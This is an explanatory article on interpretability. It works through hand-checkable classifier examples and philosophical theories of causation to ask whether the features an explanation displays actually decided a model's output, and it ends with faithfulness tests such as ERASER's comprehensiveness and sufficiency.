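# When the evidence an explanation shows is not what decided a model's output

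## How a feature can be shown without deciding the output

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine learning model gave a particular output, because nobody can read the reason directly from the learned numbers, often millions of them, that the model uses to compute it. Many explanation methods show a few things the model detected in the input, such as a patch of a bird's wing next to a similar wing from the training photographs, or a short list of named concepts. Users tend to read what is shown as the reason for the output, and they are often right. But the display and the output can come from different arithmetic, so an explanation can show something the model detected strongly even though other things decided the output.

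A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as species of bird. Its earlier layers turn the input into *features*, a word that here covers anything the model computes about an input and passes on: how well some patch of a photograph matches a stored picture of a woodpecker's head, for example, or a score for the concept "striped". Each feature has an *activation*, the number that measures how strongly it is present. The last step, the *decision layer*, holds a learned *weight* for every pairing of a feature with a class. It multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products, which gives each class a *class score* (also known as a logit). The class with the highest score is the output. If $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $w_{j,c}$ its weight for class $c$, the score of class $c$ is

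$$s_c = \sum_j w_{j,c}\, a_j ,$$

and the single product $w_{j,c}\,a_j$ is the *contribution* of feature $j$ to class $c$. Some decision layers also add a fixed number per class, which belongs to no feature.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a classifier of this kind, ProtoPNet, whose features are matches to *prototypes*, stored pieces of training photographs. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with an activation of 6.499 and the wing matched a prototype wing with 4.392. The decision layer computed a weighted sum of all the matches. Chen and colleagues compare the full record to a scoring sheet. A full sheet would describe the decision layer completely, but with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, it would have to list 2,000 matches, each with a weight for every species. Somebody has to choose which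 matches to show, and those may not be the ones that decided the output.

### Four display rules

A *display rule* determines which features an explanation shows. Four are worth telling apart.

- **Highest activation.** Show the features with the largest $a_j$. ProtoPNet's short display follows this rule. The number of prototypes on show is fixed before any image comes in, as Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, point out, so it cannot adapt to how close the decision was.
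- **Largest weight.** Show the features with the largest $w_{j,c}$ for the output class $c$.
- **Largest contribution to one class.** Show the features with the largest $w_{j,c}\,a_j$ for the output class.
- **Largest contribution to the margin.** The *margin* is the score of the output class $c$ minus the score of a named rival $k$. Show the features with the largest $(w_{j,c}-w_{j,k})\,a_j$.

The highest-activation rule uses no information from the decision layer. The largest-weight rule does use that layer's weights, but once the output class is known, it uses no information from the input, so every photograph with the same output gets the same explanation.

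### The penguin example

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A toy ProtoPNet sorts pictures into emperor penguins and royal penguins using five prototypes. It divides each picture into four patches, computes the similarity between every patch and every prototype, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype as that prototype's activation. In the first picture the bottom-right patch matches the royal beak with a similarity of 8, and no other match in the picture exceeds 3. The second picture is a counterexample they constructed by changing two activations. (The names of the prototypes are for the reader's benefit; the network has only the stored patches.)

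| Feature | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first picture | Activation, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first picture, the emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the output is royal. For the second picture, the emperor score rises to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 while the royal score stays at 115, so the output is emperor.

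If there is room for only one prototype, the highest-activation rule shows the royal beak both times, with the same activation of 8. "Because it has a royal beak" makes sense as an explanation of the output "royal penguin" but not of "emperor penguin". The display also implies that no other activation exceeds 8, but that does not determine the output. If both emperor prototypes and the black back all reached 8 and the crests were absent, emperor would win by 216 to 120.

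The largest-weight rule shows the royal crests for the first picture because 15 is the largest royal weight, even though the crests are barely present there. For the second picture, the emperor beak and the emperor neck patch tie under this rule. The two contribution rules agree in this example. Both show the royal beak for the first picture (80) and the emperor neck patch for the second (70).

One way to test whether the output depended on the features in these displays is to set one feature's activation to zero at a time and recompute the scores. The table gives each feature's contribution to the winner's margin and the output after zeroing that feature.

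| Feature | First picture: contribution to royal's margin | Output without it | Second picture: contribution to emperor's margin | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | −10 | royal | 60 | **royal** |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | −30 | royal | 70 | **royal** |
| Black back, white belly | −2 | royal | 2 | emperor |
| Royal beak | 80 | **emperor** | −80 | emperor |
| Royal yellow crests | 30 | royal | −30 | emperor |
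| Margin | 68 | | 22 | |

Zeroing a feature subtracts its contribution from the margin, so with two classes the output changes exactly when the contribution is larger than the margin. In the first picture, only zeroing the royal beak changes the output, because only its contribution of 80 exceeds the margin of 68. In the second, zeroing the royal beak widens emperor's lead from 22 to 102, so the output stays the same. Zeroing either the emperor beak or the neck patch changes it, because their contributions of 60 and 70 both exceed 22.

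In the second picture, the royal beak makes the largest single contribution in magnitude, at −80, but it counts against the output. A display without signs can lead readers to take it as support. Difference-making theories of explanation hold that a factor explains an outcome when its presence matters to that outcome. A question for these theories is whether a feature explains the output only if zeroing it would flip the result.

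### Why the margin matters

The two contribution rules agree on both penguins, but the simpler one-class rule fails once classes share evidence. Both species have a black back and white belly. If we add 100 to that feature's weight for each class, the weights become 107 for emperor and 105 for royal. The feature's activation is 1 in both pictures, so every score goes up by 100. The emperor and royal scores are now 147 and 215 in the first picture, and 237 and 215 in the second. The margins are still 68 and 22, so the outputs don't change. But the shared feature now makes the largest contribution to royal in the first picture, at 105 against the royal beak's 80, and the largest contribution to emperor in the second, at 107. Under the one-class rule, the explanation for both outputs would be plumage that can't be used to distinguish the two birds. The margin rule gives the same answers as before,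 because the difference between the feature's two weights is still 2.

The general point takes one line. Adding a constant $d$ to feature $j$'s weight for every class adds $d\,a_j$ to every score, and the difference between any two scores stays put:

$$(w_{j,c}+d)\,a_j-(w_{j,k}+d)\,a_j=(w_{j,c}-w_{j,k})\,a_j .$$

The model's outputs do not determine $d$. Training usually settles on a value, for instance because it penalises large weights, but that value reflects the penalty. The classifier's reported probabilities do not determine $d$ either. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) work through the two-class case in *DiffGradCAM*. Softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, reduces to $1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$, which depends only on the difference between the scores.

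The scale of activations and weights, taken separately, is also arbitrary. If we multiply the activation of the neck patch by 3 and divide its weights by 3, every contribution and every output stays the same. But its activation in the first picture becomes 9, so the highest-activation rule would explain the output "royal" by an emperor's neck. This rescaling is somewhat artificial in a prototype network, since all activations come from the same similarity formula. It is a more serious worry when features come from different sources and have no common unit. Contributions to the margin avoid both problems, but they still depend on what counts as the absence of a feature, which the penguin example takes to be an activation of zero.

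Shared evidence of this sort occurs in real classifiers. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used an algorithm to extract ten visual concepts from its internal response to beagles. They then computed how much each concept contributed to the beagle score and how much to that score's margin over the score for English foxhound, a breed the network often confuses with the beagle. One concept that ranked high for the beagle score mattered much less to the margin. Several of the important concepts raised both scores, as evidence for a hound of some kind would, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled. Another concept favoured the foxhound, even though it was extracted from beagle pictures. When the comparison was instead with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network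 confuses with beagles less often, more of the ten concepts favoured the beagle.

Visser and colleagues checked whether the margin ranking reflected the network's behaviour by removing the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over the one-class ranking was clearest for concepts that counted against the target class. The extracted concepts reproduce the network's internal values only approximately, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the sizes of the contributions and put more trust in their order and signs.

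Experiments on pixels provide stronger evidence. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated work that Wang and Wang published in 2022. They made tiny changes to photographs, guided either by an explanation of one class score or by an explanation that subtracts the rivals, and measured the effect on nine networks. Changes guided by the one-class explanation raised the class's score, while changes guided by a contrast with the strongest rival raised its probability and the network's accuracy, as one would want from an explanation of the output. In a second experiment, they used bird photographs for which a network gave substantial probability to two species. They kept only the regions that a heat map marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred everything else. The runner-up's share of the two species' combined probability rose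 from 0.288 to 0.461 with the one-class heat map and to 0.759 with the contrastive one, which put it well ahead of the original winner.

When a model has many classes, someone has to choose which rival to compare the winner with, and the choice affects the explanation. Eriksson and colleagues also tried subtracting the average over all rivals and got results very close to the one-class explanation. Piland and colleagues likewise found that averaging over the rivals can reproduce the familiar one-class heat maps on ordinary ImageNet networks. They see this as an advantage, because they want a drop-in replacement that still works when someone has deliberately trained a network to give misleading heat maps without losing accuracy. But it seems to be a drawback when the question is why one class beat another. Nearly all of the 999 rivals in the average were never in contention, so subtracting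 it removes hardly any of the evidence that the winner shares with its closest competitor. The runner-up is usually a better rival to use for that question.

Researchers who study language models use score differences for the same reason, with the possible next words as the "classes". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal values between two runs of a model, discusses a test in which the model has to continue a sentence that mentions Mary and John with the right name. Some components of the model raise the scores of both names. Subtracting one score from the other cancels their effect and leaves the effect of the components that favour one name over the other.

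### Downstream and upstream gaps

In the second penguin picture, the match is accurate, and the royal beak does have the highest activation, 8. The display misleads because it leaves out the weights applied after the activations, which let other features outweigh the royal beak. This is a *downstream gap*, a gap between the displayed feature and the output. In a classifier with a single decision layer, anyone with access to the weights can close the gap by multiplying the activations by them. When many more layers follow the feature, as they do for most internal features of language models, its effect on the output is much harder to work out.

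An *upstream gap* occurs between the input and the feature's activation, when the display gives a misleading picture of what raised the activation. For example, ProtoPNet computes its similarities on a coarse grid, seven cells by seven for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph to show where the match was. The value in one cell can depend on pixels well outside the square it covers in the enlarged grid. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) shows a case from ProtoTree, a related classifier, where the enlarged patches suggest a comparison between tree branches, although the bird also counted towards the match. *This looks more like that* (2021) examines a prototype for the class "horse" whose ProtoPNet heat map marks the lower left corner of the picture. It traces the activation back through the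 network's layers to get a finer map of the pixels behind it.

Closing either gap leaves the other open. Suppose that the royal beak's activation of 8 in the first penguin picture came partly from the snow behind the bird. The feature's contribution to the margin would still be 80, and zeroing it would still flip the output. A user would be wrong to conclude that the network had recognised a beak, even though the decision layer's arithmetic was correct.

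## What makes a feature explanatory

Zeroing a feature is a rough test of whether it made a difference to the output, and philosophers disagree about what making a difference involves. The disagreement often has no practical effect. If removing one feature flips the output, as with the royal beak in the first penguin picture, nearly all the accounts below count that feature as explanatory. The accounts give different answers when the model has more evidence than it needs.

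Suppose a model chose class $c$ over class $k$, and three features bear on the choice. Let A, B and C stand both for the features and for their activations, and let the margin of $c$ over $k$ be

$$m = 4A + 4B + 0.1C - 3 .$$

For one input, A = B = 1 and C = 10, so the margin is 4 + 4 + 1 − 3 = 6. The −3 is the difference between the fixed numbers that the decision layer adds for the two classes. C has the highest activation, so a display that shows only the feature with the highest activation would show C.

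| Features set to zero | Margin | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | $c$ |
| A | 2 | $c$ |
| B | 2 | $c$ |
| C | 5 | $c$ |
| A and C | 1 | $c$ |
| B and C | 1 | $c$ |
| A and B | −2 | **$k$** |
| all three | −3 | **$k$** |

No single removal flips the output, but removing A and B together does. The same table shows that either A or B alone is enough to keep $c$ ahead, by 1 in each case, while C alone leaves $c$ behind by 2. A *minimal sufficient set* is a set of features that guarantees the output under stated assumptions about the other features, but no longer does if we drop any member. With absent features set to 0, the minimal sufficient sets here are {A} and {B}.

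Redundancy like this can do harm. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a bank whose model rejects a loan applicant. The bank explains that the applicant's employment contract is too short. But the model learned from biased records and would have rejected the applicant anyway because of ethnicity. The short contract is like A, and ethnicity is like B. Citing only the contract suggests that a longer one would have helped, and it hides the illegal ground for rejection.

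### Dependence and intervention

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. A, B and C each fail it, since $c$ still wins when any one of them is removed, though A and B pass as a pair. Lewis also allowed a cause to work through a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, but no such chain links A to the output. The only step between them is the margin, and the output did not depend on the margin being exactly 6.

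One reply on Lewis's behalf is to describe the outcome more precisely. McDonnell discusses the stock example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Without Suzy, the window would still have broken, but not at exactly that moment, so the breaking at that moment depended on her. Similarly, we could explain a classifier's margin of 6 instead of its output. The margin depends on all three features, by the amounts they contribute (4, 4 and 1). That is useful information, but it doesn't answer the question of why the model chose $c$, since someone who asks that probably doesn't care whether the margin was 6 or 5.

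On James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation needs a roughly true generalisation that connects changes in X, which may be one variable or several, with changes in the outcome. At least one change to X must alter the outcome, and that change must be an *intervention*. Buijsman quotes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. An intervention sets X, overrides whatever would otherwise have set X, affects the outcome only through X, and is statistically independent of other causes that reach the outcome by a different route. Overwriting an activation just before the decision layer meets these conditions. Blurring the beak in a photograph generally doesn't count as an intervention on the beak feature, because the blur may also alter the features for the neck and the crest.

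If activations cannot be negative, no intervention on A alone changes the output, because the margin never falls below 2. Intervening on C alone never brings it below 5. An exact generalisation holds for A and B together: with C at 10, $c$ wins if and only if A + B exceeds 0.5. From this, a user learns both which two features matter and how far their activations would have to fall to change the output. In the loan case, the same approach shows that the applicant would have to change both the contract and their ethnicity, which is absurd.

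### Sufficient sets

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) described a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Those other conditions were sufficient together with the short circuit, but not without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

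If each feature in the redundancy example is either at its present value or at zero, $c$ wins exactly when A or B is present, regardless of C. A isn't strictly an INUS condition, because it is sufficient by itself, but Mackie allows for this by requiring a cause to be "at least" an INUS condition. A fails another of his requirements, because saying that A caused the outcome usually implies that no separate sufficient condition was present, and B was present.

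Mackie discussed this situation using the example of a man shot by a firing squad, where two bullets pass through his heart at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him without the other, so neither was necessary for his death, but it was necessary that at least one hit him. Mackie thought that our ordinary concept of cause doesn't deal clearly with such cases and that we are free to add a rule that counts both bullets as causes. His account therefore supports "the model chose $c$ because A or B was present", but leaves open whether A or B individually counts as a cause.

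Michael Strevens developed this idea into what he calls the *kairetic* account. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) takes physical causal connections for granted and uses a theory like Mackie's to interpret the causal claims we make about them. His book *Depth* turns the theory into a procedure. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure starts with a set of true statements that causally entails the event, then extracts the difference-makers by removing whatever the entailment does not need.

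In this example, we start with the margin formula, the three activations, and the fact that activations can't be negative. If we remove "C is 10", the margin is still at least 5. After also removing "B is 1", it is still at least 1. If we removed "A is 1" as well, the margin could be as low as −3, so we have to keep that statement. We can weaken it to "A is above 0.75", which is still enough to secure the output. If we had removed A before B, we would have had to keep B instead. On this account, a feature qualifies if it is a difference-maker in at least one true model of the event, so A and B both qualify.

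The order of the steps matters, however. If we weaken before we delete, we can reach "A is above 0.5 and C is 10", which also entails the output, but we can't delete either statement. C is now needed because A's contribution no longer reaches 3 by itself.

Another difficulty is deciding how far to weaken an explanation. "A + B is above 0.75" covers more cases than "A is above 0.75" and still entails the output. Strevens needs some limit on weakening, or explanations would become lists of unrelated alternatives. *Towards an Account of Complementarities and Context-Dependence* (2025) gives the example of a cup that shatters because either a cat knocked it down or an acid attacked it. Strevens rules out such mixtures by requiring that the causes in one explanation work by similar physical principles. "A + B is above 0.75" seems to meet this requirement, because the decision layer treats the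 two features identically. But contract length and ethnicity would also meet it if they had equal weights in the bank's model, and a regulator would certainly want to see those two separately.

Stephen Yablo addresses this choice of level in his work on *proportionality*. In his best-known example, from 1992, a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red patches, pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was scarlet" is true but too specific, since it suggests that she would not have pecked at crimson. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since it suggests that she would have pecked at blue. "Because it was red" fits what Sophie responds to.

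Exact activations in a display are often too specific, like "scarlet". "A was 1" suggests that 0.9 might not have been enough, while "the model found some matching feature" is too general, like "coloured". With C at 10, the proportionate explanation is that A + B was above 0.5, because $c$ wins exactly when that is true. McDonnell adds that the surroundings can change which explanations mislead. If the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, neither "scarlet" nor "coloured" misleads anyone. Similarly, "A was 1" misleads nobody if A can only be 0 or 1.

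### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the most detailed treatment of redundant causes. They describe a situation with variables and equations, then ask whether the outcome depends on a factor under some permitted *contingency*, meaning a setting of other variables. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of their definition that differ in which contingencies they permit. All three count a single factor as a cause whenever it passes the but-for test.

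His example of redundancy is a forest fire in which lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The original definition and its 2005 update allow us to suppose there was no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. For the classifier, suppose B is 0. The margin is 2 with A present and −2 without it, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. C is not a cause, provided each feature can only be present at its actual value or absent, because $c$ wins whenever A or B is present and loses whenever both are absent, with or without C.

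Halpern's modified definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. B was 1, so we can't hold it at any other value. The cause is now A and B together. Each is only part of a cause, and C is not part of one.

The modified version has a practical advantage. If the −3 in the formula is changed to −7, the margin for the same input falls to 2. Now $c$ requires both A and B, so removing either one flips the output. A is a cause in both models under the older definitions, but under the modified definition it is a cause in the second model and only part of a cause in the first. The modified definition therefore shows whether someone who wants a different output has to change one thing or two.

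Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue for one version as *the* definition, and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful. Different approaches often converge, which is some reassurance. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) studied a version of the NESS test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. He gave conditions under which this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and they hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered. Listing minimal sufficient sets is therefore often close to doing a Halpern-Pearl analysis in a different notation.

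### Contrastive questions

The margin used so far already includes the rival class. Peter Lipton argued that any answer to "why P rather than Q?" should include such a contrast. His *Difference Condition* requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual history of not-Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies this condition to AI systems, using the example of a classifier that recognises a crow. The crow's beak, feathers, wings and feet might all help to explain the output "crow", but they don't explain why the output was "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have them too. An answer to that question should cite a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

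Suppose that C's margin weight of 0.1 is the difference between a weight of 5.1 for $c$ and one of 5.0 for $k$, while A and B have weights of 4 for $c$ and 0 for $k$. C then adds 51 to the score of $c$, far more than A or B does, but it also adds 50 to the score of $k$. A and B add nothing to the score of $k$, so the Difference Condition favors them, as long as we already count them as causes. The condition doesn't define what a cause is, so its result in cases of redundancy depends on the theory of causation we combine it with.

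Lewis's rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q gives a different result from his theory of causation. The rule is to cite something in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. If the model had chosen $k$ with C still at 10, A + B would have been at most 0.5, so neither A nor B could have been at 1. A and B can therefore both be cited, although each fails the but-for test.

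Different features may separate a class $c$ from different rivals, and people who ask why the output is $c$ rather than "magpie" want the features that separate $c$ from "magpie". Miller also reports an objection by Dennis Temple, who held that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?" But a classifier outputs one class, so "the output is $c$ and not $k$" is logically equivalent to "the output is $c$". Temple's reading would therefore wrongly make the question the same whichever rival we named.

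The table collects the verdicts on the redundancy example, with each feature either at its actual value or at zero.

| Account | A or B, taken singly | A and B as a pair | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: dependence | no | yes | no |
| Woodward: intervention on the output | no | yes | no |
| Mackie: INUS | unclear, since each is redundant | "A or B" is not redundant | no |
| Strevens: kairetic, deleting first | yes | no, one of them can go | no |
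| Halpern-Pearl: original and updated | yes, each is a cause | no, the pair is not minimal | no |
| Halpern-Pearl: modified | part of a cause | yes | no |
| Lipton: Difference Condition | yes, if it is a cause at all | yes, if it is a cause at all | hardly, since $k$ shares it |

None of them favors the feature with the highest activation. They differ in how they divide the credit between A and B, and it is safest to display both and say that either would have been enough.

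### What the verdict depends on

C's exclusion is less certain than it appears from the last column, because it depends on several choices, and changing any of them can reverse it.

One of these choices is the rival class. Suppose there is a third class, $l$, and the margin of $c$ over $l$ is 0.2A + 0.2B + 0.9C − 3, which for this input is 6.4. Setting C to zero lowers this margin to −2.6 and changes the output to $l$, so C alone passes the but-for test. If someone asks why the model chose $c$ over both rivals, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and C is the only feature in both. The runner-up is still $k$, because the margin of $c$ over $k$ is only 6. Comparing the winner only with the runner-up, which is usually sensible, would therefore miss the one feature whose removal changes the output.

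Mackie made a similar point about what he called the *causal field*, the range of cases within which a cause has to make a difference. If we ask why a man got skin cancer and compare him with his earlier self, the answer may be a dose of radiation. But radiation can't be the answer if we compare him with other men who received the same dose. Likewise, a feature that is equally active in every bird photograph can't explain why two of them received different labels.

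The value that stands for "absent" matters as much. Zero is natural for a match that did not occur, but researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average over many inputs. Suppose the averages are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 10 for C. Replacing A and B with their averages leaves a margin of 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the model still chooses $c$. It also chooses $c$ with all three features at their averages, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. Compared with an average input, this output leaves nothing for the three features to explain. Either reference point is legitimate, but an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't state which one it uses.

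Whether a set of features is sufficient also depends on which other features may vary, and how far. {A} was sufficient because B and C could not fall below zero. Some features, including many concept scores, can be negative. If C could fall as low as −20, A alone would no longer be enough, because with B at 0 the margin would be 4 − 2 − 3 = −1. The minimal sufficient sets would then be {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. C would appear in as many of them as A or B, although it contributes only a quarter as much as either.

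Intermediate values can have the same effect. Under the older Halpern-Pearl definitions, if A may take the value 0.6, we can consider the contingency in which A is 0.6 and B is 0. The margin is then 0.4 with C and −0.6 without it, so C becomes a cause. Halpern gives a similar example of an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two voters on the losing side are not causes of the victory, but under the older definitions they become causes if we add a third candidate whom nobody votes for, because there are now more ways in which people could have voted. The modified definition doesn't count either these voters or C in the 0.6 case as causes. It does count C as a cause once C can fall to −20, because lowering C and removing A would together flip the output.

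Even the choice of intermediate variables can change what counts as a cause. Halpern returns to the forest fire and adds three variables: lightning only, match only, and both. The modified definition now calls lightning a full cause, because if we hold "match only" at its actual value, which is false, there is no fire without lightning. He defends this result because anyone who adds these variables presumably cares *how* the fire started. It is a little uncomfortable for neural networks, since two networks could give identical outputs for every combination of A and B, one by adding them up and the other through internal units for "A only", "B only" and "both". A would be part of a cause in the first network and a full cause in the second, and tests that look only at inputs and outputs could not tell the two apart.

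### Are models the kind of thing that has causes?

Most of these accounts are about causes, and Buijsman doubts that they apply to trained models. A trained model is a mathematical function that fits some data, and software in general is an abstract specification that many machines can run. Abstract objects don't cause anything. A chip running the model does contain causal processes, and other philosophers think these explain an output. Buijsman replies that users want to understand the function, which is the same on every machine. If a faulty chip printed $k$ for the input above, the model's output would still be $c$.

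He keeps counterfactuals. They are puzzling in pure mathematics, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and he borrows a solution that uses impossible worlds. The practical answer is simpler for a classifier, because we can find out what it would output with A at zero by setting A to zero and running it. He then goes through Woodward's four conditions with the word "cause" removed, and argues that changes to a model's inputs or internal parts can satisfy them.

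If that is right, the verdicts that rest on counterfactuals keep their content, and "cause" becomes shorthand for "what the output depends on". But an equation by itself lacks the direction that causes have. We can solve the margin formula backwards and infer from a margin of 6, with A and B at 1, that C is 10, yet nobody would say that the margin explains C. Buijsman recovers the direction from the link between the abstract model and the machines that run it, which compute the features first. Strevens's account loses more because it requires causal entailment, and without causes only its deletion procedure carries over.

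Karimi (2026), in *Position*, takes nearly the opposite view, that all questions about explaining AI are causal. He treats a network's layers and outputs as the variables of a causal model, and offers proofs that knowing the true model is necessary and sufficient for answering such questions. But he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model's predictions, which assumes much of what Buijsman disputes. For a single decision layer, he and Buijsman would agree on every number in the tables above.

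### Does relevance depend on who asks?

A more radical objection is that no feature is explanatory in itself. Bas van Fraassen, whose view Miller summarises, held that context supplies a why-question's alternatives and its standard of relevance. The class $l$ example supports him to some extent, since C was irrelevant to one question and decisive for another, even though the activations and weights were the same.

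The person asking chooses only the rival, the reference value and the range of variation. After that, the weights determine whether removing A and B flips the output, whatever the user's interests. A display that answers "why $c$ rather than $k$?" with C alone is wrong for every user who asks that question.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez goes further and recommends dropping the word "explanation" for neural networks. He argues that theories of scientific explanation don't fit them, because in a nonlinear network the effect of one input depends on all the others, so no simple law connects inputs with outputs. He adds that many different settings of the weights predict equally well, and that we cannot verify which of them produced a given output. His first point is serious for deep networks, but it doesn't apply to a decision layer that only multiplies and adds. The second seems mistaken for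 anyone who has the model's files, because they can read the weights that training arrived at, even if the training data didn't determine a unique set. An outsider who sees only the outputs can't read the weights.

Páez proposes replacing explanation with a pragmatic notion of understanding, which he measures by how successfully a person can use the system. It's reasonable to care about this, and an incomplete explanation may be good enough for some purposes. But we still need to ask what the output depended on, as the loan case shows. A bank clerk who believes that short contracts explain the rejections might predict them very well as long as the two grounds occur together, but would still give this applicant useless advice.

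### When similarity itself explains

Many of these displays show similarities, such as a patch of an image that looks like a stored patch. Under all of the accounts above, a similarity explains an output only if the output depends on it.

In some classifiers, similarity to a stored example decides the output. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. Suppose an input has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored woodpecker, and the closest stored example of any other species is a jay at 0.7. The classifier outputs "woodpecker", and "it looks most like this woodpecker" correctly explains that output. The same holds for a prototype network with one prototype per class, if each prototype has the same positive weight for its own class and zero weight for the others, and the layer that applies these weights adds no constants. The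 prototype with the highest activation then always belongs to the winning class. With several prototypes per class, this is no longer guaranteed, because two moderate matches to one class can add up to a higher score than one strong match to another.

Even in the nearest-neighbour case, the label is explained by a comparison of similarities. The woodpecker's similarity of 0.9 would have led to a different label if the jay had been at 0.95, so a display that shows only the woodpecker leaves out half of the reason. Redundancy can also recur. If a second stored woodpecker has a similarity of 0.85, deleting the first one doesn't change the label, so by the but-for test neither woodpecker mattered.

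The second woodpecker, however, would determine the label only if the first were missing, just as Billy's rock would break the window only if Suzy's had not. Halpern handles Suzy and Billy by adding variables for whose rock actually hits, and the same method works here. If we hold fixed the fact that the second woodpecker was not the nearest example and then delete the first, the jay determines the label. The first woodpecker is therefore the cause, and the second is a backup. A decision layer that adds up its evidence has no such order, so A and B in the earlier example had to share the credit.

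Similarity can also accompany an output without contributing to it. McDonnell notes that when a gun goes off, the bang and the muzzle flash occur together because both result from the firing, and neither causes the other. Similarly, some systems compute an output and then separately look up training examples that resemble the input. The output and the examples depend on the same internal features, so they will often agree, and a user may well find the examples convincing. But if deleting those examples from the lookup would not change the output, their similarity to the input does not explain the output.

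## How to test whether the features shown decided the output

Researchers usually test whether an output depended on the features an explanation shows by changing something and running the model again. They can remove those features, remove everything else, or train a new model without those features. They report the results as measures of *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation shows what produced the output, as opposed to how convincing it looks. But the tests measure different ways that features can matter, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

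### Removing what was shown, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used tests. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of texts in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Suppose a model reads a text $x$ and gives its output class $c$ a probability of $p_c(x)$, and an explanation shows a set of words $R$. Let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the text without those words and $x_R$ the text reduced to those words alone. Then

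$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p_c(x)-p_c(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p_c(x)-p_c(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness is high when the model's confidence drops after the displayed words are removed. For sufficiency, low values are good, because they mean that the model was almost as confident with only the displayed words as with the whole text.

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a set of words. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods on the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also test random rankings for comparison, because the raw numbers depend on the model. One method, LIME, scores words by perturbing an input many times and fitting a simple model to the responses. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for random words.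 Removing the words ranked highest by attention weights, which the model uses to combine information from different words, lowered confidence by only 0.129, although this ranking agreed better than LIME's with the words that people had marked.

The two tests can also disagree. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the attention ranking was slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

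A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, suppose the margin of class $c$ over class $k$ is 2A + 2B − 3, with A = B = 1. The margin is 1, so the output is $c$, but only because both features are present. The table compares this conjunctive case with the earlier redundancy example, where either A or B was enough.

| Change | Conjunction: margin and output | Redundancy: margin and output |
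|---|---|---|
| none | 1, $c$ | 6, $c$ |
| remove A | −1, **$k$** | 2, $c$ |
| keep only A | −1, **$k$** | 1, $c$ |
| remove A and B | −3, **$k$** | −2, **$k$** |
| keep only A and B | 1, $c$ | 5, $c$ |

If the model needs both A and B to produce an output, removing A changes the output, but keeping only A doesn't preserve it. If either feature is enough, keeping only A preserves the output and removing A has no effect. The removal test measures whether the output depends on A, as in Lewis's but-for test, and it meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention if we overwrite the activations directly. The keep-only test measures whether A is enough to produce the output, which is closer to what Mackie and Strevens look for.

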